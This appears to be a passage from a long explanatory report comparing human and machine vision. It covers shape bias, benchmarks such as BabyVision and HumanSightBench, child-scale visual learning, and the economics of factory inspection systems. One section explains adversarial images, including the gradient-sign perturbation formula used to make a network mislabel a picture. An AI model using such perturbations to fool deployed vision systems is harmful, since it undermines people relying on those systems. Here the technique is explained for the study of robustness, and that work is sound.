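The best-known difference between human and machine recognition is that people rely more on shape and standard neural networks rely more on texture. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported tests with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that named one of the two objects, 96% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22% for ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet. When the same kind of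 network was trained on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of various paintings, the figure was 81%. Much of the reliance on texture therefore came from the training pictures rather than the network's design.

Larger networks trained on more images have narrowed the gap with people on this measure from 74 percentage points to 9. In 2023, Google researchers reported that ViT-22B, which has 22 billion weights and was trained on about four billion images, chose the shape 87% of the time.

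But a network biased toward shape may still use it poorly. In an earlier experiment, researchers rearranged objects in a way that kept the local edges but destroyed the overall form. People's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. The networks had evidently been using pieces of outline without taking into account how they fitted together.

In September 2026, Biyu He's group at New York University published a larger study of this kind in *iScience*. *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) describes how the group took pictures of cats, butterflies, cars, corn on the cob and other things, and altered their overall shape, internal parts and texture separately. More than 200 networks did worse than people at recognizing the objects from overall shape alone. Voss presents this as a structural problem that more data or larger networks would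 not solve. The study does show that the usual designs and training methods share this weakness, but it can't show whether the weakness would persist at scales or with methods that the group didn't test.

Another experiment suggests that scale helps. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested 50 people and 1,038 models on recognizing objects broken into fragments, with 12 possible answers. Most of the models barely beat chance, and only those trained on about five billion images began to approach human performance. Large multimodal models still have trouble with shape. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that they matched flat shapes correctly less than 80% of the time when both texture and orientation changed, compared with nearly 100% for people.

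Outlines are only one source of information about shape. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) points out that shading, shadows and edges inside the outline also carry some of it, especially from unusual angles. For three-dimensional shape, a different kind of training seems to have closed the gap between networks and people. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) tested networks that had learned from sequences of views of the same scene, along with information about how the camera moved. These were the first networks to match people's accuracy in the experiments. People also learn by moving around objects, which photographs from the web don't allow.

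### Small changes that fool a network

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a network mislabel a picture by changing its pixels so slightly that people saw no difference. Such pictures are called *adversarial images*. A year later, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues turned a correctly labelled panda into a "gibbon", with 99.3% confidence, by a simple recipe:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

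Here x is the original picture, L is the network's error, and ∇ₓL measures how the error would change if each pixel value rose slightly. The attacker changes every pixel value by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the error. Training uses much the same calculation to adjust the network's weights rather than the pixels.

The recipe works because many tiny changes can add up. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies each of them by +0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. If an attacker moves every value by 8, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and always in the harmful direction, the total shifts by 3,072 × 8 × 0.01, or about 246. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by only about 4. This explains why a network can withstand a lot of ordinary noise and still fail on a picture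 designed to fool it.

The main defence is to attack the network during training and teach it the right labels for the attacked pictures. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues studied how well this defence could work on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 pictures in ten classes. Networks get nearly all the unaltered pictures right. Under a strong attack that could change each value by up to 8, the best earlier network was right about 71% of the time, and theirs reached 74%. From a small test, they estimated that people would get about 90% right. People fall short of 100% partly because some attacks change what the picture appears to show.

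Networks trained in this way in 2018 scored below 50% on comparable attacks, so better methods and more scale have together closed more than half of the gap with human performance since then. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to their results and estimated that matching people by scale alone would take on the order of 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. A hundred thousand processors, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need more than 300 years for that, even though the task is only to sort tiny pictures into ten classes. The estimate extrapolates far beyond their results and assumes that training methods stay the same, so a better method could make it irrelevant.

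Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed in 2018 that images designed to fool networks also cause some extra errors in people who see them for less than a tenth of a second. In 2022, an MIT team designed images to disturb single neurons in macaque IT and found the neurons about as easy to disturb as the units of networks trained to resist attacks. The monkeys' recognition as a whole is evidently more robust than its individual neurons, and nobody has fully explained why. Training networks to resist attacks also appears to make them somewhat more brain-like. Mineault reports that Muzellec and Kar found the features of such networks easier to predict from neural activity.

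### How much a child has to see

Children learn to recognize objects from far less varied material than networks usually get. People move their eyes about four times a second, so a five-year-old who has been awake 12 hours a day has had roughly 300 million glances. The training sets of five billion images that help networks recognize fragmented objects are about 16 times larger. They also show a much wider range of things, since most of a child's glances fall on the same few rooms and faces.

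Young children can recognize objects well even in distorted images. In a study published in 2023, Lukas Huber and colleagues tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 on such images. Even the four- to six-year-olds did better than networks trained on ImageNet, and like adults, they relied mainly on shape.

To see what a network can learn from such experience, researchers use video from cameras on children's heads. In work published in 2024, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained networks on 200 hours of unlabeled video from one child, recorded over two years and covering about 2% of the child's waking hours. On average, their best networks reached about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet. With Wai Keen Vong and Wentao Wang, they also trained a network on 61 hours of one child's video together with the words spoken to the child. Given a word and four pictures, it picked the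 right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So a generic network can learn a fair amount from a small part of one child's experience, though still much less than the child learns.

Estimates of the remaining gap have fallen sharply. In 2021, Orhan estimated by extrapolation that the learning methods of the time would need between a million and a billion years of human-like visual experience to match people on ImageNet. In 2023, he increased network size and image resolution along with the amount of video, and the new estimate was 20,000 hours. That is 2.3 years of continuous video, or about four and a half years of a child's waking life.

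The later estimate is more credible because it stays closer to the experiments. The largest experiment used 5,000 hours of video and a network with 633 million weights, and the estimate is for four times as much of each and twice the resolution. But it covers only accuracy on ImageNet, not the distorted pictures that four-year-olds can recognize, for which Orhan's 2021 estimates were even larger. The network also needs some labelled pictures to learn the category names.

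Suitable video is also scarce. BabyView, a newer collection of higher-quality recordings from many families, had grown to nearly 900 hours by 2025, less than a twentieth of what the 2023 estimate requires. Networks trained on an earlier release improved with more data but still performed well below networks trained on curated photographs, and the shortfall was greater for vision than for language.

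## Visual tasks that are easy for people and hard for current models

The networks that neuroscientists compare with monkeys mostly name objects. A multimodal model contains a similar network but passes its output to a language model, which can try to answer any question about the picture. Multimodal models can interpret a scientific chart but lose track of a line where it crosses another. Researchers published several tests of such weaknesses in 2026. Scores on one test rose so quickly that it is unclear how long the weaknesses will last.

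### How a multimodal model takes in an image

The software first cuts the image into small squares called *patches*. If each patch is 32 × 32 pixels, an image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels becomes 1,024 patches, each with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. An *image encoder*, a neural network trained on many pictures, turns each patch into a list of numbers that also reflects the patches around it. A smaller network then converts these lists into *tokens*, the units in which a language model handles text. The language model receives the image tokens and the question's tokens and writes its answer one token at a time.

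According to Alibaba's Qwen team, each token in its Qwen3.8-27B model is a list of 5,120 numbers. A token could therefore in principle hold everything in an image patch of 3,072 values, but what it contains depends on training.

Visual detail can get lost at several points. Many systems shrink large images first, and halving the height and width removes three-quarters of the pixels. Cutting the image into patches splits a long, winding line into dozens of pieces that the model has to rejoin, although it removes no detail. Developers have often trained encoders to match photographs with their captions, and captions rarely mention the exact curve of an edge. The language model may give the image tokens too little weight compared with what it has learned from text. A model that reasons in writing describes the line in phrases such as "the line goes left, then down", which are much less precise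 than the line itself.

### BabyVision and KidVis

In *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested models on 388 puzzles like those in children's activity books. They chose about 100 example pictures from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, then searched the web for similar ones. Two experts had to agree on each answer and confirm that it came largely from the picture. The 22 types of puzzle include matching a figure to its shadow, following a line through a tangle, counting the blocks in a stack and continuing a pattern of rotations.

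Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1% on the test. When it came out in January 2026, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 49.7% over three runs. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. The adults answered every question about counting stacked blocks correctly, while no model got more than 21.2% of those questions right. On one line-following task, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3% and most of the other models scored at or near zero.

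Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to 80 children from one school, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds, a gap of about four questions on this short test. The claim in the paper's abstract that even three-year-olds solve such tasks effortlessly is too strong, since Gemini 3 Pro outscored them despite its obvious weaknesses.

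*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on ten other tasks, such as reading clocks and finding a shape hidden among lines. GPT-5 averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a low of 48 on visual tracking. The human average was 95.3, but it came from only three children, aged six and seven.

### BabyVision seven months later

Qwen3.8-Max scored 82.0% on BabyVision, according to Tabbit's *Qwen3.8 Max* (2026), a page on a site that collects benchmark results. The page reproduces Alibaba's release post of 3 August 2026. The copy is probably accurate, because its scores for an earlier model match those in Qwen's model card for the smaller Qwen3.8-27B. The 82.0% is for the version that Alibaba hosts, since Qwen states that the downloadable version accepts only text. Alibaba (2026) also announced that Qwen3.8-Max ranked second in Vision Arena, where users vote on models' answers.

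Developers often report a second score, with the model allowed to write and run code. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, a model card from April 2026, gives both scores, and the company's *Kimi K3*, from July, gives the one with code. The other scores below come from Alibaba, except for Gemini 3 Pro's.

| Model | BabyVision without code | BabyVision with code |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.7% | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.8% | 68.5% |
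| Kimi K3 | – | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.9% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.5% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 82.0% | 91.3% |

Without code, the gap between adults and the best model shrank from 44 points to 12 in about seven months. Larger models don't explain all of this. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.7%, while Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier model of the same size, scored 28.9%. In January, a Qwen model with 235 billion weights had scored 22.2%.

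Most of Qwen3.8's gain more likely came from better training than from a new design, because it builds on the same architecture as Qwen3.5, although Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues had both suggested that progress might require new designs. It is unclear how much of that training resembled BabyVision's puzzles. Practice on similar puzzles helps a little. When Chen and colleagues trained a small model on 1,400 of them, its score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%.

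### HumanSightBench and the questions that were left

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) is a larger test, with 2,876 questions in 21 groups. For a question to be included, three adults had to solve it independently within a minute. They could zoom and pan but not edit the image. If one of them made a slip, the question could stay in after another review. The team also dropped questions that someone could answer without seeing the picture.

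GPT-6 Astra solved 65.6% of the questions and Qwen3.8-Max 63.9%. A question counted as solved if any of three tries was right, whereas Humanity's First Exam requires every try to be right. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on a single try must therefore lie between 22%, if it solved each of those questions only once, and 65.6%, if it solved them every time. If it had the same chance p on every question and try, then

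1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.656

and p is about 30%.

The scores varied widely by task:

| Task | Questions | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing items in a grid | 81 | 92.6% | 63.0% |
| Recognizing shapes | 247 | 89.9% | 84.2% |
| Following lines | 25 | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| Reading charts | 475 | 78.7% | 67.4% |
| Judging orientation | 108 | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Recognizing characters | 484 | 53.9% | 66.9% |
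| Counting | 131 | 27.5% | 22.9% |

In an earlier round, before the team added GPT-6 Astra's updated results, eight models all failed 61.8% of the counting questions on every try. Some of these questions may not be easy for people either. One asks how many rings in a picture have exactly the same colour as a marked ring, and the answer is 106. A person would have to find nearly two rings a second to finish within a minute. The team's rules were supposed to exclude questions that need extensive counting.

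After people had approved the questions, Su and colleagues removed those that models had already mastered. They don't report which models they used, what counted as mastery or how many questions they removed, and the removal could have lowered the scores a lot. Suppose a model can answer 9,000 out of 10,000 questions. If the test-makers remove 7,000 that models always get right, its score will fall from 90% to 67% (2,000 out of 3,000). If they had started with 4,000 questions, of which the model could answer 3,000, removing 1,000 of those would also lower its score to 67%, but from 75%.

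The 65.6% is therefore GPT-6 Astra's score on the questions that remained, and it doesn't estimate how well the model sees in general. Counting scores show how much the choice of questions can matter. Qwen3.8-Max solved 22.9% of HumanSightBench's counting questions in three tries, but Alibaba reports that it scored 82.4% on CountQA, an older test of counting objects in photographs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 10.7% on HumanSightBench's counting questions and 68.6% on CountQA. The questions also differ in other ways, so selection may not explain the whole gap.

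Chen and colleagues describe no such filter for BabyVision, so its original 49.7% score is better evidence that models had trouble with ordinary puzzles of these kinds. However, the researchers still chose which kinds to include.

### Why models get these questions wrong

The encoder may fail to pass on the necessary detail. In 2024, Shengbang Tong and colleagues collected pairs of clearly different images that CLIP, a widely used encoder, represented almost identically. Multimodal models did badly on questions about the differences. Wang and colleagues suggest that cutting an image into patches causes a related problem by breaking up continuous lines, but they didn't test this. On HumanSightBench, Qwen3.8-Max solved 80% of the line-following questions, compared with 32% for the older Qwen3-VL-235B. There are only 25 of these questions, but if the newer model still uses patches, cutting up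 the image can't be much of an obstacle.

In other cases the encoder keeps the detail and the language model doesn't use it. Stephanie Fu and colleagues tested this in 2025 by comparing multimodal models with their encoders. On tasks such as judging depth or matching points between two pictures, a simple readout of the encoder's output did much better than the whole model, which often performed close to chance. A better encoder alone would therefore not have fixed these failures.

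Models also sometimes report what they expect to see instead of what the picture shows. One HumanSightBench picture has the letters "cirto" in an explosion-shaped speech bubble. Four leading models read them as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", on all three tries. Wang and colleagues report that models shown a cat with five legs often say it has four. VLMsAreBiased, a 2025 benchmark, uses many such pictures, including an Adidas-like logo with four stripes instead of three. Models at the time averaged about 17% on its counting questions. According to the post that Tabbit reproduces, Qwen3.8-Max now scores 88.3% on the benchmark.

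Expectation seems to be a partly separate problem from the others. Qwen3.7-Plus did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on BabyVision without code (64.7% against 55.9%) but much worse on VLMsAreBiased (36.6% against 74.1%). Expectation also can't explain why a model takes a wrong turn in a maze, because the text it was trained on gives no clue to the route.

Chen and colleagues attribute these failures to a *verbalization bottleneck*, in which models translate pictures into something like language before reasoning about them and lose whatever words can't express. People solve a maze by tracing it with a finger, while a model writes out a list of turns and may switch to the wrong line at a crossing. As support, they describe failures like this and cite their training experiment, which raised the small model's scores in three of the four categories but lowered its score for tracking, the hardest category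 to put into words. This result is weak evidence because the drop was only 1.2 points, or about one question, and within tracking the model got worse at mazes but better at metro maps.

Models also do badly on these puzzles when they answer by drawing. Chen and colleagues tested three image generators on *BabyVision-Gen*, which has 280 of the puzzles adapted so that a model can answer by marking the picture. The best generator, Nano Banana Pro, averaged 18.3%, and all three scored zero on mazes and on tracing connected lines. Drawing should have helped if words were the main obstacle. The low scores don't rule out a language bottleneck, though, because image generators may lack the reasoning that the puzzles need, and a traced path had to follow exactly the right route.

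The rise to 82.0% is stronger evidence against the bottleneck as Chen and colleagues describe it. Qwen3.8-Max answered in words, without code, and still solved most of the puzzles that were supposed to be hard to solve verbally. A model can generally still use the image tokens while it writes, so it doesn't have to rely on its written notes. Some wrong answers probably come from crude verbal notes, but this seems to be a tendency that training can change.

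### What zooming, cropping and code add

Jiarui Zhang and colleagues showed in 2025 that the size of an object in a picture affects how well models answer questions about it. Models often attended to the right place even when they answered wrongly, and automatically cropping the picture around that place improved their answers. This means that the problem with small details was often that the model processed the right spot too coarsely. An object 64 pixels wide and 64 high covers about four patches of 32 × 32 pixels. If the picture is cropped around the object and enlarged four times in each direction, the object covers 64 patches, and the encoder has many more tokens to represent it.

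Besides zooming, a model that can run code can measure colours, compare two shapes pixel by pixel or mark a path. Claude Fable 5's score on BabyVision rose from 42.5% to 90.5% when it could run code, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 28.4% to 81.2%. Code also narrowed the gap between the six models in Alibaba's August comparison, whose scores ranged from 28.4% to 82.0% without it and from 68.3% to 91.3% with it. On ZeroBench, a set of harder visual puzzles, code raised Qwen3.8-Max's score from 24% to 49%, counting a puzzle as solved if any of five tries was correct.

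These gains show that the models often had a workable method for solving a puzzle but couldn't get the necessary facts from the image without code. They don't show whether the encoder or the language model caused the failures, because a program can solve a maze by testing every open square without either of them identifying the path. For the same reason, a score achieved with code measures something other than the model's vision. That may not matter to someone who just wants a puzzle solved, but using code takes extra time, and it is harder to write a program that can tell whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb.

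### Whether the gap is lasting or closing

Each new test in 2026, including Humanity's Sixth Sense in October, has found simple things that the best models can't do, which suggests that the deficit may last. But models closed nearly three-quarters of their gap with people on BabyVision within about seven months, which suggests that developers can close such gaps soon after someone measures them.

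Optimism about BabyVision depends on whether the models learned to see better or just learned its kinds of puzzle. HumanSightBench provides a rough check, because it came out after the rise and five models have scores on both tests:

| Model | BabyVision without code | HumanSightBench, any of three tries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 82.0% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.5% | 37.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.8% | 42.2% |
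| Qwen3-VL-235B | 22.2% | 32.4% |
| GLM-4.6V | 17.6% | 24.0% |

The five models rank in the same order on both tests, except that GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6 swap places. Models that did well on BabyVision mostly did well on a newer test with different questions, including many about text and charts, which suggests that much of the improvement was real. However, five models is a small sample, and removing mastered questions may have lowered some models' scores more than others'.

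For most kinds of visual task in these tests, the gap between people and models seems to be closing. Following lines was among the models' worst weaknesses in January, but by November two models could solve at least 80% of a small set of line-following questions in three tries. Exact counting in crowded pictures is the weakness most likely to last. Counting stacked blocks was one of the hardest tasks in BabyVision, and counting was still the hardest task in HumanSightBench.

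Another test made in the same way wouldn't show whether the gap between people and models is closing. As long as models fail at anything, test-makers can remove the questions that models have mastered until the best model scores 65%. The number of questions they had to write would be more informative. If they had to write three questions that are easy for people to find one that models failed in 2026, and thirty in 2027, the gap would be closing even if the best score on each new test were the same.

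## What makes a narrow vision task feasible and worth automating

A vision system on a production line has to answer the same question about nearly the same picture thousands of times a day, while a multimodal model has to handle any question about any picture. That consistency makes some narrow tasks so much easier that factories were automating them in the early 1970s. Whether a system also pays for itself depends mostly on how accurate it has to be and how much work there is to spread its cost over.

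### How narrowing a task removes difficulty

In the 1990s essay *Is Computer Vision Still AI?*, Fisher observed that practical vision systems are generally more successful when their task is narrower. Systems at the time guided welding robots, inspected keyboards and computer chips, counted teabags and graded tomatoes.

In *Deep Nets*, Yuille and Liu (2018) explain why wider tasks are so much harder by counting possible images. Suppose a graphics program draws a single object and has 13 settings for things such as camera position, lighting and surface texture. If each setting can take 1,000 values, the program can draw 1,000¹³, or 10³⁹, different images. That was about 10³⁰ times the size of any dataset in 2018. At 30 images a second, a person sees only about 10⁹ a year.

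When a factory bolts the camera above a conveyor belt, shuts out the daylight and sends only one model of bracket along the belt, most of the 13 settings stop changing. If only the bracket's position across the belt and its rotation still vary, there are 1,000², or one million, possible images. A line that makes 100,000 brackets a day produces that many pictures in ten days.

The count exaggerates the problem, because neighbouring values give nearly identical pictures and a network doesn't need all of them. But even with ten values per setting there are 10¹³ images, about 2,000 times the five billion that some large networks train on. The difficulty depends largely on whether a network can learn the effect of each setting separately. If it can, 130 well-chosen images, ten for each of the 13 settings, might in principle be enough, but if it has to see the combinations, no dataset will ever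 be large enough. Yuille and Liu doubted that the networks of 2018 could cope, and expected the solution to involve models that build scenes out of reusable parts. Networks have since become much better at unfamiliar pictures, so the number of combinations was evidently less of a barrier than they feared. Their argument still explains why narrow tasks came first, since a network can handle a million similar pictures whether or not it learns the settings separately.

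Yuille and Liu also describe an experiment that tested a detector on finding a sofa in a computer-generated room. Its average precision was a perfect 1.0 from some camera angles and 0.1 from another. A household robot has to work from all of these angles, but an engineer who can fix the camera in place can choose a good one.

A narrow task is also easier to test. The parts a factory inspects this week are a fair sample of next week's, at least until a lamp ages or a supplier changes the metal. No sample of street scenes represents future scenes as reliably. Yuille and Liu note that driving datasets almost never include a baby sitting in the road. They expected networks to do very well on medical images because an organ's surroundings vary little. The pancreas, for example, is always close to the duodenum.

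Reducing the number of categories also helps. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) trained one type of network with 80 combinations of category count, training-set size and network size. They fitted a formula that estimates the share of people's time on a visual decision that a system would save. The smaller system below has 250,000 weights and 25,000 training images, and the larger one has 5 million weights and 100,000 images.

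| Categories | Time saved by the smaller system | Time saved by the larger system |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 91% |
| 10 | 86% | 96% |
| 100 | 70% | 89% |
| 500 | 35% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 64% |

The figures for two categories are slightly lower than for ten because people make two-way choices quickly, which leaves less time to save. Beyond ten categories, the added difficulty for the machine outweighs the extra time saved. Most of the 461 work tasks the team examined have fewer than ten categories, so ImageNet, with its 1,000 categories, is a poor guide to what most employers need.

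Airport screeners spend about 24% of their time on visual tasks with at most 15 categories each, such as spotting a suspicious bag. Li and colleagues estimate that an industry sharing its systems would automate nearly all of that work. By contrast, zoologists spend 13% of their time on visual tasks with about 250 categories, mainly species, and less than half of that work would be worth automating.

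### Passing doubtful cases to a person

Designers can also have a narrow system refer unclear cases to a person. An inspection system, for example, can pass parts that look clearly sound, reject those that look clearly broken and send the rest to an inspector. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, points out that the same mark can be normal variation in one context and a defect in another. Inspectors can often tell the difference because they know the material and the consequences of a wrong decision.

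Li and colleagues cite theoretical work by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues on how to divide such cases. The best policies assign the machine the cases it can predict with high confidence and leave the uncertain ones to people. Under this division, showing people the machine's predictions adds little, because people tend to give them too little weight and make less effort when the predictions seem certain.

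This arrangement works only if the system's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. A network can give a wrong answer with high confidence, as with the altered picture of a panda. Factories therefore still need to spot-check parts that the system passes with high confidence, especially after any change on the line.

### Factory vision from 1973 to anomaly detection

In 1973, Hitachi built one of the first factory machines that used vision, to attach gold wires to transistor chips. Women had done this work and the step before it by hand, as many as 1,000 of them in one factory, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Automatic Wire Bonding Equipment (AWE)*. The machine photographed each chip with a television camera, converted the picture to pure black and white, and located the electrodes. It made its connections in 0.2 seconds on average, according to the museum's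 *Development of automatic wire bonders for transistors*.

*A Transistor Wire-Bonding System Utilizing Multiple Local Pattern Matching Techniques* (Kashioka, Ejiri and Sakamoto, 1976) describes a system that found a chip by matching small patterns in the microscope image. The designers knew exactly what the chip looked like, so the system only had to find its position, without recognizing anything new or judging quality. One minicomputer controlled up to 50 bonding machines, which spread the computer's high cost over a great deal of work. *Evolution of Real-time Image Processing in Practical Applications* (Ejiri, Miyatake and colleagues, 2000), a later history of Hitachi's machine vision, credits faster image processing with making many other factory and office uses possible.

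Finding defects is harder than finding a known chip, because a defect can take many forms. The simplest methods compare each part with a picture of a good one or measure something such as the width of a hole. They work when good parts look almost identical, but work badly on wood or brushed metal, where every good piece has a different grain.

A neural network can learn to ignore the grain, but it needs examples, and examples of defects are slow to collect because good factories produce few. If one part in 1,000 is defective, a factory has to make about a million parts to collect 1,000 defective ones, and some kinds of defect may still be missing.

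*Anomaly detection* avoids the problem by learning only from good parts. PatchCore, which Karsten Roth and colleagues published in 2022, is a well-known example. A network already trained on ordinary photographs converts each small patch of a good part's image into a list of numbers, and the software stores a representative selection of these lists. When a new part arrives, the software converts its patches the same way and measures how far each list is from the closest stored one. The largest distance mostly determines the part's anomaly score, and the factory rejects parts that score above a threshold it has chosen.

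The usual test for such methods is MVTec AD, a 2019 collection of more than 5,000 pictures of 15 products and materials, such as screws, pills and leather. PatchCore scored up to 99.6% on AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen defective item gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen good one. Even the remaining 0.4% matters in a factory, where good parts far outnumber bad ones. Among 99,900 good parts, an average of about 400 would score higher than a randomly chosen defective one.

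Harder conditions lower the scores a lot. A successor to MVTec AD, released in 2025, includes transparent and overlapping objects, very small defects and changes of lighting. The leading methods of the time averaged below 60% on a measure of how well they outline the defective area. The earlier 99.6% is on a different measure, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the low scores suggest that the earlier ones depended partly on tidy pictures.

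### How accurate human inspectors are

People are the usual alternative, and they make many mistakes. In a 1983 handbook on human reliability, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann put the lowest error rate at about one in 1,000, mainly for very simple accept-or-reject tasks. In 1975, Colin Drury and John Fox gave 20% to 30% as a more typical range for the complicated inspections that factories mostly need.

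Experts are not necessarily much better. *Visual inspection reliability for precision manufactured parts* (See, 2015) tested 82 inspectors who check parts for US nuclear weapons. Each examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, but also 35% of the good ones. Using the inspectors' own confidence to decide which parts needed another look was not an effective way to improve accuracy.

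Industry sources give similar figures for electronics, though they have an interest in making people look unreliable. The Association for Advancing Automation's *The Case for Machine Vision vs. Human Vision* estimates that inspectors find about 90% of the faults they are looking for on bare circuit boards, and fewer on assembled ones. Instrumental, which sells automated inspection, says inspectors catch at most 80% of defects in electronic devices. Some factories therefore have several people inspect the same device. If each inspector caught 80% independently, two would together catch 96%. In practice they probably catch fewer, because the second is likely to miss a faint scratch that the first missed.

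Human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare defects, and on a good production line fewer than one item in 100 is defective. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for a tool. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

Instrumental, which sells automated inspection, reports that a surprising number of manufacturers have tried it and then deliberately chosen human inspectors, because manual inspection is easier to set up and its limits are well understood. This report is more believable because it goes against the company's commercial interest.

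### When one real alarm in six is good enough

Suppose a factory makes 100,000 parts a day and 0.1% of them, or 100, are defective. A vision system catches 98% of the defective parts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Defective parts (100) | 98 | 2 |
| Good parts (99,900) | about 500 | about 99,400 |

Of the roughly 598 flagged parts, 98 are really defective, or about one in six. In general, if p is the share of parts that are defective, h the share of those that the system catches and f the share of good parts that it flags,

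share of alarms that are real = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

When defects are rare, this share depends mainly on the ratio of f to p. If defects became ten times rarer, the false-alarm rate would also have to fall about tenfold for one in six alarms to still be real.

Most of the alarms are false, but the system may still save a lot of work. If checking a part by hand takes ten seconds, checking all 100,000 takes 278 hours, or about 35 eight-hour shifts. Checking only the 598 flagged parts takes about 100 minutes.

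The person rechecking the flagged parts also makes mistakes. With the error rates of See's inspectors, that person would confirm only about 83 of the 98 defective parts and throw away about 175 good ones. If such inspectors checked the whole output themselves, they would catch 85 defective parts and throw away about 35,000 good ones. The comparison is rough, because See's inspectors had a different task and a different mix of parts. Still, it suggests that the system might mainly save labour and good parts, while hardly changing the number of defects caught. A factory that wants to catch more could recheck with a more precise measurement, or scrap everything flagged. If a part costs 20 cents, scrapping 500 good ones costs $100 a day.

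The same system would be a nuisance if every alarm stopped the line for a minute, because false alarms alone would stop it for more than eight hours a day. If the parts hold a car's brakes together, two missed defects a day may be too many, so the factory would use the system in addition to its existing checks.

### What a system costs and what it saves

A system can work well and still cost more than it saves. In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Svanberg, Li and colleagues estimated how often this happens across the US economy. From a government database of almost 20,000 work tasks, they identified 420 that a vision system might do, such as checking that a tray holds the right items. They asked people familiar with each job how accurate a worker has to be at the task. They then compared the cost of a system that accurate with the pay of the people now doing the task.

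Their formula for the system's cost over five years can be written as

C = E + D + T + Σ [(M + K × D′) / 1.05ᵗ + (R + K × T′) / (1.05 × 1.22)ᵗ]

The sum covers the five years from t = 0 to t = 4. The one-off costs are engineering (E), training data (D) and the computing needed for training (T). Each year adds maintenance (M), the computing needed to run the system (R) and K rounds of retraining, each with its own data (D′) and computing (T′). Retraining is necessary because the world changes and the original training pictures no longer match it as well. The 1.05 discounts future costs by 5% a year, and the 1.22 reflects the assumption that computing gets cheaper every year.

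The labour cost over the same period is

W = Σ (w × r × v × n) / 1.05ᵗ

Here w is the yearly wage, r adds benefits such as health insurance, v is the share of the job that the task takes up, and n is the number of workers. Automation saves money if C is less than W.

Higher accuracy raises the cost mainly by requiring more training data. In the study's formula, the number of training images grows in proportion to (1 − a)^(−1/0.12), where a is the required accuracy. Halving the error rate therefore multiplies the number of images by about 320 (2^8.3), so a system that falls just short of the required accuracy can be much cheaper than one that meets it. The factor of 320 is uncertain, especially for tasks that require high accuracy. The formula comes from systems with accuracies of up to 95%, and about 40% of the tasks need more than that.

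Engineering costs matter more for small firms, because they have to pay them however little work the system does. Svanberg and colleagues based their figure on a project that cost $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain, or about $2.87 million over five years with discounting.

One example is a small bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking whether ingredients have gone bad takes up about 6% of a baker's work. A system that took over the whole task would save 5 × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400 a year, or about $65,000 over five years with discounting. That is about one forty-fourth of the engineering cost. A baking company would need about 220 bakers on the same pay to cover the engineering, not counting data or computing. The size at which a system starts to pay for itself is its *minimum viable scale*. The bakery is far below that scale, while a factory that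 could replace 34 of its 35 inspectors might be well above it.

Vision tasks account for 1.6% of pay in US businesses outside farming, but only 23% of that pay goes to tasks that firms would save money by automating. Even a company with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work. If a single system for each task could serve the whole country, the share worth automating would rise from 23% to 88%.

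The 23% figure is fairly robust to changes in any one assumption. Cutting engineering costs to a fifth, halving data costs or lowering the accuracy requirement each raised it to 33% at most. It rose to 49% in a "bare-bones" case, where data and computing were free and a small team did the engineering. According to Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, costs have to fall exponentially for the share of tasks worth automating to rise linearly. Some tasks would not be worth automating even with a $1,000 system, because so few people in each firm do them.

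The estimate has weaknesses. Its engineering cost comes from a single IBM project that predicted time series and did not involve vision, and workers may not know their own error rates well. Most importantly for judging whether narrow vision is useful early, the study counts only wages saved. Its total would therefore exclude the optical mouse, which replaced no paid work, and the extra checks made when a camera inspects every part where inspectors had checked only a sample. The 23% is an estimate of the share of existing visual work that firms would automate, and the total value of narrow vision could be much larger.

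### Why a later study found 11%

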